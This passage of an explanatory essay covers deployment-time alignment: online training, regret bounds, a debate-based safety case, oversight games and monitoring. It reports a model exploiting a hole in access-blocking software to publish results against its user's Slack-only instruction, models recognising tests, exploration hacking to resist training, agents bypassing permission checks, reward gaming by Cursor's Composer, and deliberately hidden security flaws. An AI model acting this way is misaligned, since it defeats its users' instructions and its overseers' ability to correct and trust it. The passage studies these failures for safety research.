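In a more direct test, researchers would give copies of a model the same fault at different rates, such as hiding failed tests from users in 2%, 10% or 30% of cases. Each copy would help design its successor's training, and the process would repeat for several generations. Researchers would also train a comparison group of successors without the model's help, since the fault might fade for unrelated reasons. If each generation multiplied a 10% fault rate by 0.9, about 5.9% would remain after five generations. If each multiplied it by 1.1, it would reach 16.1%. Researchers could easily tell these figures apart with a thousand test cases per model, but would need several chains of successors to allow for differences between training runs. The starting rate above which the fault grew rather than shrank would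 mark the edge of the basin.

To address Gillen's objection, the experiment should include some faults that appear only under conditions that neither the developers nor the model can test during it, such as much longer tasks or greater freedom to act. If the basin is real and broad, these hidden faults should shrink along with the visible ones. If Gillen is right, the visible faults should disappear while the hidden ones stay the same or grow.

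If hidden faults persisted in today's models, defenders would have to explain why more capable ones should do better. Evidence that the faults shrank would carry less weight, because critics could still answer that a planted habit is simpler than a motive the model developed by itself, and that a more capable system might recognise the experiment and behave well until it was over.

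## Training that continues during deployment

A model that behaves well only until an experiment ends could also behave well only until training ends. Even a model that does not do this may get worse after release, because training covers only some of the situations it will meet. Users bring new kinds of tasks, and their habits change as they come to rely on the model, so a reviewer who read every file in the first month may have stopped reading them by the sixth.

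OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. In one case, its user told it to post results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the software that blocked outside access, then published them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the software blocked them. Models may also be able to recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

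The proposed solution is to keep training the model after release. The developer continues to evaluate the model's outputs and uses those evaluations to update it. The model will still make mistakes on a new kind of task, but only until it has received enough feedback. There is also no later period without training in which the model could start to behave differently.

### How many mistakes before correction

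The theory of *online learning*, which studies learners that act and learn at the same time, puts a limit on these mistakes. In each round, the learner chooses a policy, pays a cost and takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced that cost. Its regret is its total cost minus that of the best single policy. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the bound

$$\text{regret}_T \le \tfrac{3}{2}\,G D \sqrt{T},$$

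where $T$ is the number of rounds, $G$ is the steepest slope of the cost and $D$ is the greatest distance between two policies. The costs must be convex, but they can otherwise change completely from round to round.

If $G$ and $D$ are both 1, the excess cost is at most 15 after 100 rounds, 150 after 10,000 and 1,500 after a million. The bound on the total keeps growing, but the bound on the average per round falls from 0.15 to 0.0015.

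Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply a bound of this kind to a deployed AI system. Let $h$ be the most harm a single decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $\varepsilon'$ the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong when training has gone well. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss is then at most of order

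$$h k \sqrt{T} + h\,\varepsilon'\,T.$$

The table uses made-up values of $h = \$100$, $k = 50$ and $\varepsilon' = 1\%$, and ignores constant factors.

| Decisions | Loss while adapting | Loss from remaining errors | Loss if every decision went as badly as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $250,000 | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| 1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $100 million |
| 25 million | $25 million | $25 million | $2.5 billion |

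The bound is uninformative for the first $k^2 = 2{,}500$ decisions, because it allows every decision to go as badly as possible. After 25 million decisions, the remaining errors cause more loss than adapting does. Retraining ten times as often would cut the loss from adapting by a factor of ten but leave the loss from the remaining errors unchanged, since more training cannot correct mistakes that the judge rewards. Neural networks also violate the convexity condition, so for them even the adaptation term is expected, not proven.

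### When one mistake is too many

Buhl and colleagues call a setting *low-stakes* if $hk$, the harm the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. In other settings, a low average risk per round gives little assurance of safety. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreparable disaster in its first round, and the risk in each later round is 0.1% divided by the square root of the round number. Over a million rounds, the average risk is two in a million per round, but the chance of a disaster by then is 86%.

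Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works. They set a stricter goal, that the *total* extra chance of catastrophe must approach zero as the planned period gets longer. To make this possible, they let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations, with advice from a situation at distance $d$ adding at most $Ld$ to the risk, for some constant $L$.

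Their first result is that any algorithm that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one. The goal becomes achievable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, which has no catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) summarises the method as acting alone in situations close to those the algorithm has already asked about and asking for help in all others.

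This suits a surgical robot with a surgeon standing by. But it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as its mentor, which helps little with work the mentor can't do safely either.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Throughout deployment, the developers use debates to judge the agent's actions and retrain it on the outcomes.

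The argument rests on four claims: the agent has learned in training to play the debate game well, playing well means being mostly honest, this honesty lasts through deployment, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

### Whether training has found good play

The first claim requires both debaters to be close to the best possible strategies, not just at a local optimum, where small changes no longer help. The developer would need a proof that models of realistic size can play such strategies, signs that further training brings little gain, and a reason to think that training has reached them rather than stopping at a local optimum. For this last requirement, Buhl and colleagues can cite only results for games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that.

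The main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some behaviour so that training never rewards it. For example, a debater might keep a good counterargument hidden from people by never using it. If an argument turns up once in a million attempts and training samples 100,000, the chance of seeing it at all is only about 10%. If it never appears, rewards would level off just as they would at an equilibrium.

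In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models can resist training this way if someone first teaches them to. The researchers fine-tuned models to hold back on certain tasks, and the models kept doing so through reinforcement learning meant to bring the ability out. Both monitoring and adding random noise to the weights could detect these models. Training on worked examples quickly restored the hidden ability, but overseers may have no worked examples of tasks beyond their own ability. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned about suppressing exploration when they had enough information about their training. Jang and colleagues conclude that a lack of inclination to act holds these models back more than a limited ability to reason about it.

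The safety case needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't drop, it probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. But this test could mislead if the second debater holds back too, which could well happen when both come from the same model. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

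### From good play to honest answers

The developer can't check most answers directly, so it supports the second claim indirectly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation, $M$, that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a simulated human judge assess each one. Running $M$ would take far too much computing power. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and that those answers are mostly true.

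For the first part, the sketch relied on a forthcoming proof for prover–estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published one, which requires ρ-stable arguments.

It is harder to establish that $M$ is true. An experienced researcher may judge an experiment promising on the basis of hundreds of past cases, with no step-by-step argument to defend that judgment. A debater could also use one word in two senses. "Tested" might mean "runs without crashing" in one subclaim and "gives correct results" in another, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it.

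The human verdicts must also be free of large systematic errors. Trial debates on questions with known answers could measure these errors, but people who judge well in mathematics may not judge well on questions without checkable answers. Nobody knows how small the errors have to be. A model would supply most of the verdicts by imitating people, and it might deliberately misrepresent their judgements, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

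### Whether honesty lasts

The third claim is that the error rate during deployment stays below a limit $\varepsilon$, slightly above $\varepsilon'$. The argument for this relies entirely on online training, so most of the evidence concerns whether the developer has set it up properly. The developer must use debate to evaluate every action, update the model often enough, and apply the updates to every copy. Buhl and colleagues leave open what should count as one action in a data centre that runs for 12 hours.

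New tasks may also make the judge less accurate, so the developer needs fresh evidence of its accuracy as well.

### A setting that can absorb mistakes

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if a hostile system had chosen it. The developer estimates how many bad actions successful sabotage would require and shows that the agent can't take that many in one run.

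An average error rate isn't enough to show this. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, an average of 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes five bad actions in a run. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But an agent that takes five bad actions in one run out of five, and none in the others, has the same average error rate and can sabotage 20% of its runs. The case therefore needs a limit on how much errors cluster. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to build on each other, although copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

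A separate version of the model, trained as a checker, also debates each finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 30% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass all ten about six times in a million. A true paper with a 95% chance each time would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. If a false paper passes because of a bias that all ten debates share, repeating the debate adds almost no protection.

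The sketch leaves out the separate arguments needed for malicious code and escape from the data centre. The OpenAI model that found a way past its restrictions in an hour shows how much the low-stakes claim depends on ordinary computer security.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong case of this kind. In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims both fail. One partial remedy would be to judge and train on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. They also think early systems could do useful alignment research while the stakes are still low enough for the original argument to apply.

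### When the system should ask

Debating every action takes a lot of effort, and people can watch only some of what a system does. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how to allocate limited human attention. An agent that has finished training proposes an action. A control layer added to the agent chooses *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and a human simultaneously chooses *trust* or *oversee*. The human can change or stop the action only if the control layer asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the control layer asking at the right moments.

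The main guarantee is that, under two assumptions, if the AI benefits from switching from *ask* to *play* in some situation, the human is no worse off. The first assumption is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, in which a shared function $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as a player's own value whenever that player changes policy. The human's value is then $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. A switch that benefits the AI also raises $\Phi$, so the human's value can fall only if the extra term falls. The second assumption, *ask-burden*, is that this term does not fall when the AI stops asking.

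The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The guarantee then becomes trivial, because whatever benefits one player benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also prove that, in this case, if any safe pair of policies exists, then some safe pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight on its own without giving up safety.

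Approximate agreement gives much weaker protection. If each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss can reach $400\kappa$.

In the first experiment, researchers put lava in the path of an agent that had already learned a route across a grid. The overseer could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end the players intervened on 28% of steps. In the second experiment, language models with 30 billion parameters played both roles on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human's role oversaw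 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones, so at most about 0.8% of risky steps went without oversight.

No people took part, and the researchers had already marked which steps were risky. The players also learned by making the mistakes they were meant to avoid, which was harmless only because the tasks were simulated.

### Adjusting caution from experience

In a later proposal, the system doesn't have to decide when to ask. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an agent offer several actions, including a harmless baseline such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score each action. The penalty $\Delta$ is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and for the baseline. If $U$ is the agent's own score, the system takes the action with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$, so a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. After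 seeing the loss $\ell$, between 0 and 1, it updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the developer will tolerate. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a fully harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the system always takes the baseline action. Losses then stop, so $\lambda$ can overshoot $\bar\lambda$ by at most one step. Adding up all the updates gives the guarantee

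$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

If $\bar\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$, this bound allows a loss rate of up to 36% over the first 100 actions, 8.1% over the first 1,000 and 5.3% over the first 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks, and delaying the feedback by $D$ rounds only adds $D$ to the numerator.

The guarantee assumes that the baseline is harmless, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that the loss measurements are correct on average. If the judge misses half of all harmful actions, their true rate can settle at twice the target. Overman and Bayati add that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the example above allows up to 31 harmful actions while the system learns how cautious to be.

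The test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, and the least thorough patch was the baseline. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows what a system would achieve by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the most and least thorough patches, in proportions that give the same rate of flaws.

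| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved | Solved by the random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Its largest advantage over the random mixture was 1.2 percentage points, or fewer than four problems. The method also received feedback after every choice on whether the patch was flawed, which the researchers knew only because they had requested the flaws. Its ability to adapt is more impressive. When the share of sabotaged tasks jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of flawed patches stayed within about two points of the target, while an adjustable majority vote overshot the target by much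 more.

The overseers appeared more useful in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a target of 15%, the agent committed avoidable violations on 12.7% of steps, compared with 21.5% without oversight. It earned about the same reward in both cases.

### What developers do after release

Developers already collect feedback from deployed models, but much of it reaches training slowly and through people. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then restored limited access. Online training calls for the same cycle, but here people decided what to change and the model was out of use in the meantime.

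*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI uses the findings to guide safety research and revise the rules, but doesn't use users' mood as a training target. This keeps the signal useful, since a model trained to prevent visible annoyance might learn to hide its mistakes.

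Monitoring has since expanded. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of automated checks, from probes of the model's internal activity to investigating agents, that alert human responders. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, or starting helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a million responses a day, that could still mean almost 100 cases, plus any that the monitors missed.

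The coding company Cursor comes closest to online training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions to its model, Composer, into rewards and, after automated tests, releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

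Composer also learned two ways to exploit the loop. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. *The Oversight Game* discourages this habit by penalizing every question. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less.

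Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted hack becomes a bug report. This holds for faults that users or developers notice, but a subtle security flaw can stay in the code for months and count as a success the whole time.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Users would then judge complete results, which are easier to judge than single edits. But there would be less feedback to learn from, and the agent could do more damage before receiving it.
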